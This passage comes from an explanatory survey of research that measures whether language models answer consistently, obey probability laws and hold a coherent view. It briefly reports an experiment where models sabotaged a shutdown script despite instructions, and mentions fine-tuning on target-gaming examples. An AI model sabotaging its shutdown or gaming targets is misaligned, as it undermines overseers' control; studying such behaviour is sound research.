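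In 2021, Yanai Elazar and colleagues tested whether models' factual answers stayed the same when prompts were reworded. Faghih and colleagues report that the answers often changed. In 2023, SelfCheckGPT used disagreement between samples to flag false sentences, on the assumption that a model's answers are consistent when it has learned the relevant fact. Researchers also introduced semantic entropy in 2023 and developed it further in 2024. It applies the entropy calculation above to groups of answers with the same meaning. *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that semantic entropy detects only the subset of false answers that researchers call confabulations.

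Some later methods predict the entropy from the model's internal activity, which avoids the computation needed for repeated sampling. Others replace the all-or-nothing grouping of answers with degrees of similarity to make the score finer-grained. *From Tokens to Semantics* (2026) reviews several of these methods and adds its own, but reports that false answers a model gives consistently and confidently remain hard to identify.

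### When a coherent model gives different answers

*An Investigation of Model Coherence* (Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues, 2026) identifies two reasons why even a perfectly coherent model might give conflicting answers.

A model's answers may vary because the question is ambiguous. In one experiment, researchers gave models a series of problems and told them to allow themselves to be shut down. The models often sabotaged the shutdown script, which looked like self-preservation. Other researchers then stated in the prompt that complying with shutdown took priority over finishing the problems, and the sabotage largely stopped. The models may have interpreted an unclear instruction differently on different runs.

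The other is indifference, since a model with no preference must still pick an option when the question forces a choice. One study made models choose between saving the lives of people from different countries, and inferred preferences from how often they picked each option. When a later study added a neutral option, GPT-4o chose it in every comparison, so some of the original variation may have been closer to random choice.

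Graham and colleagues therefore wrote 175 short questions, each with one clear meaning and either high stakes or an obviously desirable answer. One question is whether it is fine to keep the cash from a lost wallet and post the rest back to its owner. Another comes from someone who has had four beers and wants to drive home. The model can answer in its own words, and if it always declines, or always answers that the question is unclear, that counts as one position.

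They put each question to each model 20 times. A judge model, Claude Opus 4.8, then read all 20 answers together and divided them into groups. It was told to separate two answers only if they were incompatible, meaning that no single speaker could sincerely assert both. This rule is less strict than the one for semantic entropy, because it keeps answers like "Nairobi is in Kenya" and "Nairobi is in Africa" together.

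The researchers checked the judge in four ways:

- They ran it three times on each of 5,075 sets of answers, shuffling the order. Its runs agreed 92% of the time on whether a set contained one position or several.
- A much smaller judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, matched its verdict on that question for 92% of the sets.
- It grouped all 87 artificial sets correctly, including some with one odd answer hidden among 20.
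- A program that clusters texts by similarity also split 95% of the sets that the judge had split, though it split many others too.

These checks make it unlikely that the judge reported contradictions that weren't there or missed obvious ones. They are less informative about bias, because both judges and six of the 16 unmodified models in the study are Claude models. They also can't show that the questions exclude ambiguity and indifference, which the researchers decided themselves without an independent test.

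The 16 models, all from OpenAI and Anthropic, had an average entropy of 0.06 nats, or 1.06 effective positions. A model would get this score if one of its 20 answers took a different position from the rest on three questions in ten, and it answered every other question consistently. Depending on the model, 71% to 94% of the questions produced a single position. The researchers designed the test to catch only glaring contradictions, so they don't conclude that these models are coherent. The score also doesn't measure accuracy, because a model that told the drinker to drive all 20 times would get zero, the best possible score, on that question.

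### Incoherent models that can still do mathematics

On the same test, narrow fine-tuning, which is extra training on one kind of example, raised GPT-4.1's average entropy by 0.10 to 0.85 nats. Safety researchers fine-tune models this way to study how bad behaviour arises. One of the fine-tuned versions had learned from code with security flaws, and another from examples of gaming a stated target. The insecure-code version reached 0.89 nats, or about 2.4 effective positions. When the researchers asked GPT-4.1 to describe itself 20 times, it took the same position every time, but the insecure-code version gave five incompatible identities.

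Most of these models kept their mathematical ability. GPT-4.1 gets 94% on GSM8K, a test of school-level word problems, and ten of the 13 fine-tuned versions scored between 93% and 95%. The other three fell to 85%, 78% and 74%. They were among the most incoherent, so their loss of coherence might be part of a general loss of ability. That doesn't explain the "Wolf" model, which had learned harmless-looking personal facts that together match Adolf Hitler's biography. It scored 95% in mathematics, yet it was as likely to answer "Hitler" to "Who am I?" as to "Who are you?"

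The coherence and accuracy scores come from different questions, so this is not direct evidence that training can change coherence while leaving accuracy alone. When a model contradicts itself on a question, some of its answers must be wrong. If it gives five incompatible accounts of who it is, at most one is true. The experiment does show that a model can become incoherent on some subjects without losing accuracy on others. The incoherence also seems to have been avoidable in two cases. When the researchers mixed an equal number of ordinary examples into the training data, two models trained on economics questions were as coherent as GPT-4.1.

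### Separating the effect of wording

Repetition and rewording test different things, and entropy makes it possible to separate them. Graham and colleagues asked 20 factual questions in three versions each, for example with a promise of a tip, with a threat, or with neither. They took 20 answers to each version, pooled all 60, and divided the total spread in two:

total entropy = average entropy within each version + extra entropy from pooling the versions.

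Suppose a question has only two versions. If a model always answers "yes" to one and "no" to the other, the entropy within each version is 0, so the total entropy of 0.69 nats comes entirely from the wording. If it answers "yes" half the time to both, the total is still 0.69 nats, but none of it comes from the wording.

The unmodified models' answers had a total spread below 0.08 nats, and each model took a single position on at least 17 of the 20 questions. The insecure-code and target-gaming models reached 0.54 and 0.64 nats and took more than one position on every question. Where the spread was large, most of it was among answers to the same version of a question, so these models were mainly giving inconsistent answers rather than responding to the tip or the threat.

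Faghih and colleagues seem to have found the opposite, since up to 47% of their sets of rewordings produced conflicting results even without random sampling. But they used obscure facts and mathematics problems, and many of their 13 models were small, while Graham and colleagues asked about well-known matters, such as whether lightning can strike the same place twice. Faghih and colleagues also counted a whole set as conflicting if a single wording got a different result. A few of the rewordings may have changed the question too. In a check of about 1,250 pairs, human annotators agreed that both versions asked the same thing 92% to 98% of the time, depending on the dataset.

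A good agreement score can be misleading, because a model can get one by declining to answer most questions. On a set of obscure factual questions, two of the models tested, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, gave conflicting results in only 4% and 5% of cases, by far the best scores apart from one tiny model's. They declined to answer about 95% and 97% of the time, and each got less than 1% of the questions right.

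### Why most errors can hide behind high agreement

Models sometimes get every version of a question wrong, and the finance experiment by Zhang and colleagues shows how common this can be. They altered 800 questions, mostly from professional exams, in up to ten ways, with three variants of each. The alterations included paraphrasing, translating, reordering the options and adding irrelevant text. The table gives the counts behind the percentages reported earlier.

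| | Correct | Wrong | Share wrong | Odds of being wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High agreement | 19,579 | 1,213 | 5.8% | 0.062 |
| Low agreement | 1,577 | 801 | 33.7% | 0.508 |

The odds of error are about 8.2 times higher when agreement is low. Even so, 60% of the errors are in the high-agreement row, because that row contains 20,792 of the 23,170 observations.

In 77.7% of high-agreement errors, the wrong answer was identical for every variant. The share was 100% when the researchers had only reordered or relabelled the options, and 68% for paraphrases. They also argue that the cut-off for "high" hardly matters, because raising it from 0.5 to 1 only reduced high-agreement errors from 7.2% to 5.05% of all observations. This evidence is weaker than it looks because of how they calculate agreement. Their score is 1 minus the ratio of the entropy to its maximum. With four answers (one to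 the original question and three to its variants), one differing answer lowers the score to 0.59, so nearly every cut-off above 0.6 requires all four answers to match.

The number of observations also overstates the evidence, since each of the 800 questions appears about 29 times. One persistent misconception can produce many errors, so the 60% figure is less certain than it would be if all 23,170 observations were independent.

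The two models, GPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, also tended to fail together. Both were wrong with high agreement in 159 of the 4,264 observations they had in common. That is 3.54 times the roughly 45 shared errors expected if the models made mistakes independently. At any level of agreement, they shared 282 errors, more than six times as many as expected.

Some of this excess arises because some questions are harder for all models. Suppose two models each get 20% of the hard half of a test wrong and none of the easy half, so each has an error rate of 10%. If their errors were independent across the whole test, both would be wrong on 1% of questions. They will both be wrong on 2% even if their errors are independent within the hard half. A ratio of three or six requires difficulty concentrated in fewer questions, or misconceptions that both models have learned.

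### Do consistent errors go away as models improve?

In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) counted a wrong answer as a consistent error if the model's top answer and 15 random samples all had the same meaning. On science questions, the larger Qwen and Llama models made far fewer inconsistent errors than the smaller ones, but about as many consistent errors, or slightly more. Repeating a question therefore reveals a smaller share of the errors that larger models make.

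They also tested how well various methods detect errors, scoring each by how often it rates a random wrong answer as more suspicious than a random right one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect method scores 1. Semantic entropy scored 0.82 to 0.92 on inconsistent errors, but only 0.36 to 0.54 on consistent ones.

The second result was almost inevitable. A consistent error has an entropy of zero by definition, and a correct answer can't have less than zero, so entropy can never rank the consistent error as more likely to be wrong. It is more informative that methods that don't rely on agreement also did worse on consistent errors. Classifiers trained on the model's internal activity and tested on the same kind of question scored 0.86 to 0.96 on inconsistent errors and 0.75 to 0.86 on consistent ones. Adding the internal activity of a second model raised the scores on consistent errors to between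 0.81 and 0.93. But these classifiers learn from answers already marked right or wrong, so they need an answer key at the start.

The second model helped because consistent errors often differ between models. Only 9.6% of the consistent errors made by one Qwen model were also consistent errors for a larger Llama model. This low overlap seems to conflict with the finance results and with *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025). That paper compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions and found that when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time. Random choice among three wrong options would produce 33% agreement.

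But Kim and colleagues looked only at questions that both models got wrong. Tan and colleagues started from questions that one model got wrong, and the larger model presumably got many of them right. Tan and colleagues' questions also had no list of options, so two unrelated mistakes would almost never match, and even 9.6% may be well above chance. Kim and colleagues also found that more accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. Agreement between models may therefore become less useful as models improve.

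The effect of such similarity is easy to calculate. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, consider two models that judge whether claims are true. If they wrongly accept shares p₁ and p₂ of the false claims, and the correlation between their errors is ρ, then the share of false claims that both accept is

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)).

If two models each accept 10% of the false claims and their errors are independent, they both accept 1% of those claims. If their errors have a correlation of 0.3, they both accept 3.7%. When the researchers read the models' verdicts from their internal activity, pairing models from different developers' families reduced the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted only fell from 9.8% to 8.9%. With a different way of reading the verdicts, that share rose slightly.

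A count of consistent errors can include some correct answers, because answer keys occasionally contain mistakes. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) compared 37 models on more than 12,000 questions. On seven of these, at least 36 models gave the same answer and the key marked it wrong. In six of the seven, the key was wrong or more than one option was correct.

### Stronger models and harder questions

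The link between agreement and accuracy differs between larger and smaller models. Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues (2025), in *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs*, gave 34 models six sets of multiple-choice questions, with five paraphrases of each question. Among models with more than 15 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), the more accurate ones tended to give more consistent answers across paraphrases, with a correlation of 0.79. Among smaller models, the more accurate ones tended to be less consistent, with a correlation of −0.51. Across all the models, agreement was highest among the least accurate and the most accurate.

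The left side of the U probably has little to do with beliefs. The six weakest models had almost the same scores on all six tests, between 22% and 27%, as would happen if each picked the same option number every time. The researchers kept the options in their original order, so a model that always picked the first option would agree with itself perfectly, whatever the question. On the right side, part of the correlation is arithmetic, because a very accurate model can't disagree with itself often. Graham and colleagues also found, in another team's data, that the largest model in each of three families agreed with itself more than the smallest.

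These correlations compare models. Someone deciding whether to trust a particular answer needs to know whether agreement separates right from wrong answers within one model, where the link is weaker. *Can multiple-choice questions really be useful in detecting the abilities of LLMs?* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2024) reports a test in which GPT-3.5 answered 100 questions about maternity and infant care five times each. Agreement correlated with accuracy at 0.32 for multiple-choice questions and 0.42 for written answers. The researchers suggest that SelfCheckGPT got better results because its test concerned famous people, whereas theirs required specialised medical knowledge.

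*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) reports a similar range of correlations for newer models, from 0.20 to 0.59, with the weakest for the most advanced model. On GPQA, a set of very hard science questions, that model's high-agreement answers were wrong 48% of the time. When a model's answers agree on almost every question, its agreement scores hardly vary, so they are little help in identifying its errors.

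Mehta (2026), in *When Agents Disagree With Themselves*, found that difficulty also explains part of the link in agents, which are models that use tools over several steps. Four agents answered 200 questions ten times each by searching for and reading documents. Mehta counted the different sequences of actions each agent took for each question, which isn't quite the same as counting different answers. Accuracy was 82–87%, depending on the agent, on questions with one or two sequences, and 41–65% on questions with four or more.

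A hard question can cause both errors and erratic behaviour, so Mehta adjusted for difficulty. The link between varied behaviour and error remained moderate for Gemini 3 Pro (a correlation of −0.49 between the number of sequences and accuracy) and weak for GPT-5 and Llama 3.1 70B (−0.16 each). It disappeared for Claude Sonnet 4.5 (0.01), the most accurate of the four, which was right so often that its accuracy varied little. Of Claude's errors, 61% came on questions where it behaved consistently, compared with 25% for Llama, the least consistent agent.

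On the hardest questions, consistent behaviour even seemed to go with lower accuracy for three of the four agents. This was partly because the original marking rule rejected correct answers, such as "Pasek and Paul" where the key had "Pasek & Paul". Under a more lenient rule, consistent behaviour went with higher accuracy for all four. But about 70% of the consistent answers first marked wrong on these questions were wrong.

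### What a high or low score is worth

Disagreement among a model's answers to a question limits how accurate they can be. If the question has only one right answer, the share of correct samples can't exceed the share that give the most common answer. A model whose answers split 18 to 2 is right at most 90% of the time on that question, and one whose answers split evenly among five options is right at most 20% of the time. When all the answers match, the limit is 100%, so the agreement doesn't show whether they are correct.

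The accuracy of answers that fully agree depends on how hard the questions are. In the finance experiment, 91% of all answers were correct, and only 6% of the high-agreement answers were wrong. On a harder test with only half the answers correct, 39% of the high-agreement answers would be wrong if right and wrong answers each reached high agreement at the same rates as in the finance experiment. An agreement score therefore doesn't correspond to a fixed level of accuracy, and the GPQA result suggests that differences this large occur in practice.

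The score also depends on settings that have little to do with the model's knowledge. On 20 of Mehta's questions, raising the temperature from 0 to 0.7 increased Gemini's average number of action sequences from 1.0 to 2.2, while its accuracy stayed at 75%. Claude's average rose from 1.0 to 1.7, and its accuracy stayed at 85%. At first, Gemini repeated itself in more than 99% of runs even at 0.7, until Mehta found that the service was not fully applying the temperature setting and changed a second setting. The sample is small, and an older model, GPT-4o, gained 9 points of accuracy at temperature 0.

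Agreement can show where a model's answers are unstable, but not which of its stable answers are learned mistakes. Zhang and colleagues recommend measuring how many errors occur among high-agreement answers before relying on agreement in a new field. This measurement requires a small sample of questions with known answers.

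## Do the answers obey logic and probability?

A model can give the same answer to twenty wordings of a question and still contradict that answer when asked about one of its implications. To find such contradictions, a tester asks different questions whose correct answers constrain one another, then checks whether the model's answers respect the constraint. The most common checks follow, each with an invented example of a failure.

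| Check | What must hold | A failure |
|---|---|---|
| Negation | A claim and its negation sum to 100% | 60% for rain tomorrow, 60% for no rain |
| Implication | No claim is more probable than something it implies | 20% that bitcoin ends the year above $220,000, 15% that it ends above $200,000 |
| Transitivity | If A comes before B and B before C, then A comes before C | Mozart was born before Beethoven, Beethoven before Chopin, and Chopin before Mozart |
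| Conjunction | "A and B" is no more probable than A | 10% for a rail strike, 15% for a rail strike and a fuel shortage |
| Conditional probability | P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B if A) | 50% that a bill passes, 40% that a court then strikes it down, 35% for both (it should be 20%) |
| Total probability | P(X) is the average of its probability in each case, weighted by how likely the case is | 50% for rain, 80% that a match is cancelled if it rains, 10% if it doesn't, 60% that it is cancelled (it should be 45%) |

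Testers normally ask each question in a separate conversation. Otherwise, a model that had given rain a 60% chance could subtract to get 40% for no rain, and the check would only measure arithmetic. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) reports that most models did very well on simple checks where the linked outcomes, such as two bitcoin prices, belonged to the same forecasting question. That is presumably easier than giving consistent answers to questions asked separately.

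The drawback of separate conversations is that answers vary at random between runs. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) point out in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* that nobody should discard an election model because it gives a candidate 48% on one run and 50% on the next. A useful check therefore has to measure how large a violation is.

### Early tests

In *Probabilistic coherence, logical consistency, and Bayesian learning*, Betz and Richardson (2023) trained small language models from scratch on an artificial language, so they controlled all the training data. The language had 200 names and two relations, which work like "comes before" and "comes after". The texts were written by fifteen simulated authors, who were each consistent but disagreed with one another. To measure a model's credence that a comes before b, they hid the relation word and recorded the probability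 the model assigned to "before".

For each law of probability, the researchers squared the difference between the two sides of the equation and averaged it over 1,024 random cases. They also checked transitivity: a model's credence that a comes before c should be at least its credence that a comes before b multiplied by its credence that b comes before c. A model that gives 0.9 to each step should give at least 0.81 to the conclusion. The models obeyed the negation rule but did poorly on the multiplication rule, and some broke more than 15% of the transitivity constraints.

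No single text contained a contradiction, so the models must have produced the inconsistencies by combining sources. Betz and Richardson compare this to a voting paradox. If three authors use the orders a, b, c; b, c, a; and c, a, b, then two of them put a before b, two put b before c, and two put c before a. A model that learns the majority view on each pair therefore learns a circular order that no author held.

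Lin, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Existing LLMs Are Not Self-Consistent For Simple Tasks*, looked for such circles in ordinary models. They asked about every pair in lists of 20 dated items and estimated the share of answers that would need reversing to remove all the circles. The share was 1% to 14% for GPT-4o, depending on the list, and over 50% for several smaller models.

Lin and colleagues' general formula counts the fewest changes needed to reach a consistent set of answers that includes whatever the tester takes as given. If the tester takes nothing as given, the count measures inconsistency, and if the tester supplies the whole true order, it measures errors. As with the Nairobi sheets, the inconsistency count can't exceed the error count. In practice, finding the exact minimum takes too much computation, so they report an upper estimate.

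Fluri and colleagues applied several checks to forecasts by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. They scored violations from 0 to 1 and called those above 0.2 strong. GPT-4 strongly violated the negation rule in 11% of cases, compared with 53% for GPT-3.5. They also tested Bayes' rule, under which P(A if B) × P(B) must equal P(B if A) × P(A), since both are the probability of A and B together. GPT-4 strongly violated this harder rule in 59% of cases and GPT-3.5 in 69%, a much smaller improvement than on negation.

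The same researchers also checked consistency on a question where people may disagree about the right answers. They asked GPT-3.5 whether to grant suspects bail, then changed the suspects' criminal records. In 78 of 1,560 cases, the model denied bail based on the original record but changed its decision when the record was made worse.

Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, asked four models about 24 pairs of events and combined the answers into sums that should come to zero, such as

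P(A) + P(B and not A) − P(A or B).

The models' totals were furthest from zero when a sum had more plus terms than minus terms, a pattern that psychologists have also found in people. One explanation is that the answers are pulled towards 50%. Suppose a model's underlying probabilities are coherent, with 30% for A, 20% for B without A, and 50% for A or B. If it reports 0.8 times each probability plus 0.1, its answers are 34%, 26% and 50%, and the first two minus the third is 0.10 instead of zero.

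The expression P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B) − P(A or B) has two plus terms and two minus terms, so the added 0.1s cancel and the total is zero despite the distortion. Whether a check detects incoherence can therefore depend as much on the form of the equation as on the model.

### Scoring incoherence by a sure profit

These teams scored different checks on different scales, so their results are hard to combine. Betting offers a common scale, but the amount an incoherent bookmaker is sure to lose grows with the stakes. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) therefore records only whether there is a Dutch book, a set of bets that guarantees the bookmaker a loss.

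Paleka and colleagues treat the model's probabilities as opening prices in an automatic market. The price moves as the bettor trades, which limits the profit. A bettor who moves the price of a claim from q to p receives ln p − ln q dollars if the claim is true and ln(1 − p) − ln(1 − q) if it is false, where a negative amount is a loss. The incoherence score is the largest profit the bettor can guarantee, whichever claims turn out to be true.

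Their example is a model that gives both the Democrats and the Republicans a 60% chance of winning the 2024 US presidential election. Assume that one of the two must win. The bettor's best strategy is to move both prices down to 50%. If the Democrats win, the bettor loses on their market and gains on the other:

(ln 0.5 − ln 0.6) + (ln 0.5 − ln 0.4) = −0.182 + 0.223 = 0.041.

The result is the same if the Republicans win, so the forecast scores 0.041, or about four cents. For any probabilities x and y given to a claim and its negation, the score is

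−2 ln(√(x(1 − y)) + √((1 − x)y)).

Answers of 50% for a claim and 60% for its negation score 0.010, and answers of 89% and 1% score 0.057. Both pairs add up to ten points more or less than 100%, but the second scores higher because 89% for a claim leaves 11% for its negation, and 11% is a very different forecast from 1%.

The logarithm of the probability a forecaster gave to what actually happens is also a standard measure of accuracy. The guaranteed profit is therefore how much the forecaster could improve this score whoever wins, much as the squared distance was how much they could improve the Brier score.

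The researchers tested whether this score also predicts the rest of a forecaster's error. They ran ten checks on models from 2024, with and without step-by-step reasoning, using questions from prediction markets and questions generated from news articles. Because the outcomes were known by the time of the analysis, the researchers could compare incoherence with Brier scores. A correlation near 1 in the table means that more incoherent forecasters were also less accurate. The last column, worked out from the rules, shows whether someone who always answers 50% would pass each check.

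| Check | Correlation, market questions | Correlation, news questions | Does 50% every time pass? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | 0.60 | −0.36 | Yes |
| Same claim reworded | 0.57 | 0.13 | Yes |
| Implication | 0.51 | 0.21 | Yes |
| Limits on "A and B" | 0.68 | 0.54 | Yes |
| Limits on "A or B" | 0.14 | −0.24 | Yes |
| P(A) + P(B) = P(A or B) + P(A and B) | 0.20 | 0.02 | Yes |
| Total probability | 0.20 | −0.11 | Yes |
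| P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B and not A) | 0.20 | 0.63 | No |
| Conditional probability | 0.92 | 0.71 | No |
| Conditional probability, three events | 0.78 | 0.75 | No |
| All ten together | 0.62 | 0.49 | No |

The two conditional checks have the highest correlations with accuracy on the market questions. On the news questions, the three highest correlations are all for checks that a forecaster would fail by always answering 50%. A forecaster can pass most of the other checks by keeping its answers close to 50%, which may be why they correlate less with accuracy. This is tentative because there are so few forecasters.

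The overall correlations are also less impressive than they look because, as the researchers acknowledge, better models tend to be both more consistent and more accurate. The models' error rates on a general knowledge exam correlated with the same Brier scores at 0.55 and 0.38, not far below the 0.62 and 0.49 for incoherence. A second incoherence measure correlated more strongly, at 0.85 and 0.66. It is based on how far forecasts differ from those of a coherent forecaster who estimates probabilities by sampling.

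### Comparing a direct answer with the sum of its parts

The total probability check may have done badly partly because of the questions. One item paired the space industry's revenue with control of the US House of Representatives. A forecaster who thinks the election makes no difference to revenue gives the same probability of high revenue whichever party wins, and so passes the check even if that probability is inaccurate.

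Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, built a stricter test of the same law. The model has to work out a hidden fact from records in the prompt, and Potash kept only items in which that fact makes a real difference to the answer. In one item, three fictional sources report on whether a textile plant will close. Careful sources are right 85% of the time and careless ones 55%, and the prompt gives the sources' past records. The hidden fact is whether one of them, a newspaper, is careful. The exact probabilities are 25.8% that it is careful, 11.4% that the plant closes if it is, and 37.4% that the plant closes if it isn't. The probability that the plant closes is therefore

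0.258 × 0.114 + 0.742 × 0.374 = 0.307.

Potash asked for each of these probabilities in a separate conversation, then compared the model's direct answer, p, with the sum computed from its other answers, s. The gap is the *residual*:

residual = ln(p/(1 − p)) − ln(s/(1 − s)).

The log-odds of a probability p is ln(p/(1 − p)). On this scale, going from 1% to 2% is about as big a change as going from 50% to 67%. When both estimates are close to 50%, they differ by roughly 2.5 percentage points if the residual is 0.1. Potash also measured error in log-odds, as the size of the gap between the direct answer and the exact probability. Here are four ways a model might answer about the plant.

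| Direct answer | Sum of the parts | Size of residual | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30.7% | 30.7% | 0 | 0 |
| 40% | 30.7% | 0.41 | 0.41 |
| 40% | 40% | 0 | 0.41 |
| 30.7% | 40% | 0.41 | 0 |

So residual and error can each be zero without the other, and only the error requires knowing the truth.

A residual can arise because the answers are unstable or because the judgments really conflict. To tell these apart, Potash asked some items in three wordings. Residuals of 0.4, 0 and −0.4 average out to zero, which suggests instability. Residuals of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 stay positive in every wording, which suggests a real conflict. An average of three noisy numbers still contains a third of their variance, so Potash subtracts that amount:

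persistent incoherence² = (average residual)² − (variance between wordings)/3.

For 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, this gives 0.09 − 0.01/3 = 0.087, whose square root is 0.29. The real calculation averages over 83 cases before taking the square root.

The table shows the results for seven models. For each model, the last column gives the rank correlation between the size of the residual and the error.

| Model | Mean residual | Rewording noise | Persistent incoherence | Mean error | Correlation with error |
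|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.08 | 0.16 | 0.08 | 0.34 | 0.62 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.12 | 0.34 | 0.00 | 0.38 | 0.50 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.27 | 0.37 | 0.53 |
| Grok 4.7 | 0.21 | 0.51 | 0.21 | 0.47 | 0.57 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.26 | 0.50 | 0.28 | 0.73 | 0.49 |
| GLM 5.3 | 0.26 | 0.53 | 0.11 | 0.41 | 0.55 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.37 | 0.64 | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.40 |

**GLM 5.3 and Gemini 3.8 Flash were equally coherent, with a mean residual of 0.26, but GLM's mean error was 0.41 and Gemini's was 0.73.** Their coherence scores alone give no reason to prefer either model, although GLM was much more accurate. Claude Haiku 5.5 was less coherent than Gemini but more accurate.

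Gemini's incoherence was more persistent than GLM's, but this doesn't clearly explain the difference in their error. The uncertainty ranges for persistence overlap, and DeepSeek V4-Pro was about as persistently incoherent as Gemini but had half the error. Across all seven models, incoherence and error are still related, with a rank correlation of about 0.8 between mean residual and mean error.

Within every model, cases with larger residuals tended to have larger errors. Differences in overall ability can't explain this, since each correlation involves only one model. Part of it is mechanical, because

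size of residual ≤ error of the direct answer + error of the sum.

If the direct answer and the sum are 1 apart, their errors must add up to at least 1, just as two contradictory answers must include at least one mistake. Difficult items could explain more of the correlation, as they did for Mehta's agents.

A small residual does not guarantee accuracy. Even when a model's direct answer and sum were within 0.1 of each other, its average error was between 0.21 and 0.41. Some of this error comes from items that give evidence in words such as "usually" but whose true probabilities are calculated from numbers the model isn't given. A model that takes "usually" to mean 70% when the hidden number is 85% can give perfectly coherent answers that are all wrong.

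A large residual also does not show which answer to trust. When a model's two estimates were more than 0.5 apart, the sum was closer to the truth in 64% of cases for Gemini but only 28% for Haiku.

Sometimes the comparison exposes a specific mistake. In one item, DeepSeek had to estimate how likely a battery picked from a group of 300 would be to keep most of its capacity if charged slowly. The batteries came from two production lines, and some had been charged slowly and others quickly. DeepSeek answered 67%, the rate among the batteries that technicians had charged slowly. Most of those came from the older line, where slow charging worked much better. DeepSeek's answers about each line were correct, and combining them gives the right figure, 60.5%.

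Longer reasoning didn't make the models more coherent. GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, the two most coherent, used 400 to 500 tokens of reasoning per answer, while Grok, GLM and Gemini used 4,400 to 7,200. These models differ in many other ways, so Potash also compared the three wordings of each question within each model. Answers to wordings that prompted more reasoning weren't consistently more or less coherent. The correlations were between −0.08 and 0.13, and every uncertainty range included zero.

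The models' coherence depended much more on the kind of problem. On synthetic items that gave every probability, no model's mean residual exceeded 0.055. On items that gave evidence in words and linked several claims, Gemini's mean residual reached 0.64 and Haiku's reached 0.80.

### When the two routes give different answers

Joy (2026), in *Do System One Decisions Add Up?*, tested whether reaching a specific category by way of a broad one helps or harms. The study used two classification systems, Jev and Laya, which give a probability to every option on a list. Each system sorted 2,500 short texts into specific categories, then into broad ones, and then into specific categories again, assuming each broad category was correct. One text was the question "How far is the service line from the net in tennis?", whose specific category is "distance" and whose broad category is "numeric".

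| Probability | Jev | Laya |
|---|---|---|
| "Distance", asked directly | 0.83 | 0.0001 |
| "Numeric" | 0.71 | 0.97 |
| "Distance", assuming "numeric" | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| "Distance", by multiplying the two rows above | 0.71 | 0.95 |

Laya gave "sport" a probability of 94% when asked directly. The broad question led it to the right answer. Its answers were incoherent because only one of the two judgments was good.

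Both systems were incoherent, but on a set of 1,000 requests to a digital assistant, the longer route raised Laya's accuracy from 23% to 44% and lowered Jev's from 91% to 68%. Results also went in opposite directions on the other two sets of texts. Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026) similarly warn in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* that simple ways of forcing forecasts to be consistent can make them less accurate.

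Joy's results also show that greater incoherence need not mean lower accuracy. Joy compared the probability each system gave to a broad category with the total for the specific categories inside it, on a scale from 0 for a perfect match to 1. Jev scored 0.22, 0.26 and 0.35 on the three sets, and its direct accuracy rose with these scores, from 72% to 83% to 91%. The sets differ in subject and number of categories, so this doesn't show that incoherence improves accuracy, but the coherence score would be a misleading guide to where Jev was most accurate.

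Some of this incoherence depends on the tester's assumptions. When given a request for help paying an electricity bill, Jev correctly classified it as "pay bill" with complete confidence. But it put the request in the broad category "utility", whereas the dataset puts bill payments under "banking". "Utility" is a sensible category for an electricity bill, and the two answers conflict only if "pay bill" has to belong to "banking".

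### What the checks can miss

A test can detect only violations of the relations it checks, so Fluri and colleagues warn that passing simple checks is not a reason to trust a future model completely. *OptimismBench* (2026) reports that five recent models broke the conjunction rule in 0% to 10% of cases. The same models failed 28% to 33% of the time on a check that probabilities consistently rise or consistently fall as a dose increases. A tester who used only the first check would have thought the models much more coherent than a tester who used only the second.

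*Dutch Books for Language Models* (Andrews and Sarkar, 2026) measured incoherence as the largest profit that a bettor could guarantee from models' forecasts about stock returns. Incoherence was greater when the events had richer logical connections, and irrelevant details in the prompt could increase it tenfold.

The score also depends on how the tester obtains the probabilities. In *Beyond Calibration* (2026), Qwen3.8-27B missed the negation rule by 0.12 when it stated its probabilities, but by 0.29 when the researchers took them from its scores for the first token of the answer. Jev missed that rule by only 0.06, but its probabilities for three mutually exclusive options added up to 0.14 too much.

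A model can also pass with uninformative answers. If it always answers 50%, it scores perfectly on Potash's residual whenever the hidden fact has two possibilities, because 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.5. With three possibilities, the sum is 75% instead of 50%, so the model fails. More checks would catch this model, but not one that assigns every country the same probability of containing Nairobi and calculates all its other answers from that. Its probabilities would satisfy every law in the table of checks while containing no information about where Nairobi is.

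A tester can detect this kind of empty coherence by also measuring how strongly a model commits to its answers. Betz and Richardson use the average entropy of the model's credences, which is 1 bit when every credence is 50% and 0 when every credence is 0% or 100%. A model that always answers 50% would get the worst possible commitment score. But a model that was certain of every answer on the Peru sheet would get the best possible score for both commitment and coherence, even though every answer would be wrong.

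## Do the answers add up to one view of the world?

A model could pass every check for contradictions without having one view of the world, as in the example of the unrelated mistakes about Nairobi, copper and *Hamlet*. Measuring systematic coherence therefore requires a different kind of test.

### Consistent answers that support nothing

The easiest way for a model to be consistent is to repeat itself. If it writes "Nairobi is in Kenya" 20 times, it never contradicts itself, but the 20 answers contain no more information than one. Researchers used this fact to separate consistency from coherence in an early experiment with GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020. They collected sets of five to fifteen answers to a question about theories of truth, and argued that a set is less coherent when it is less informative as a whole.

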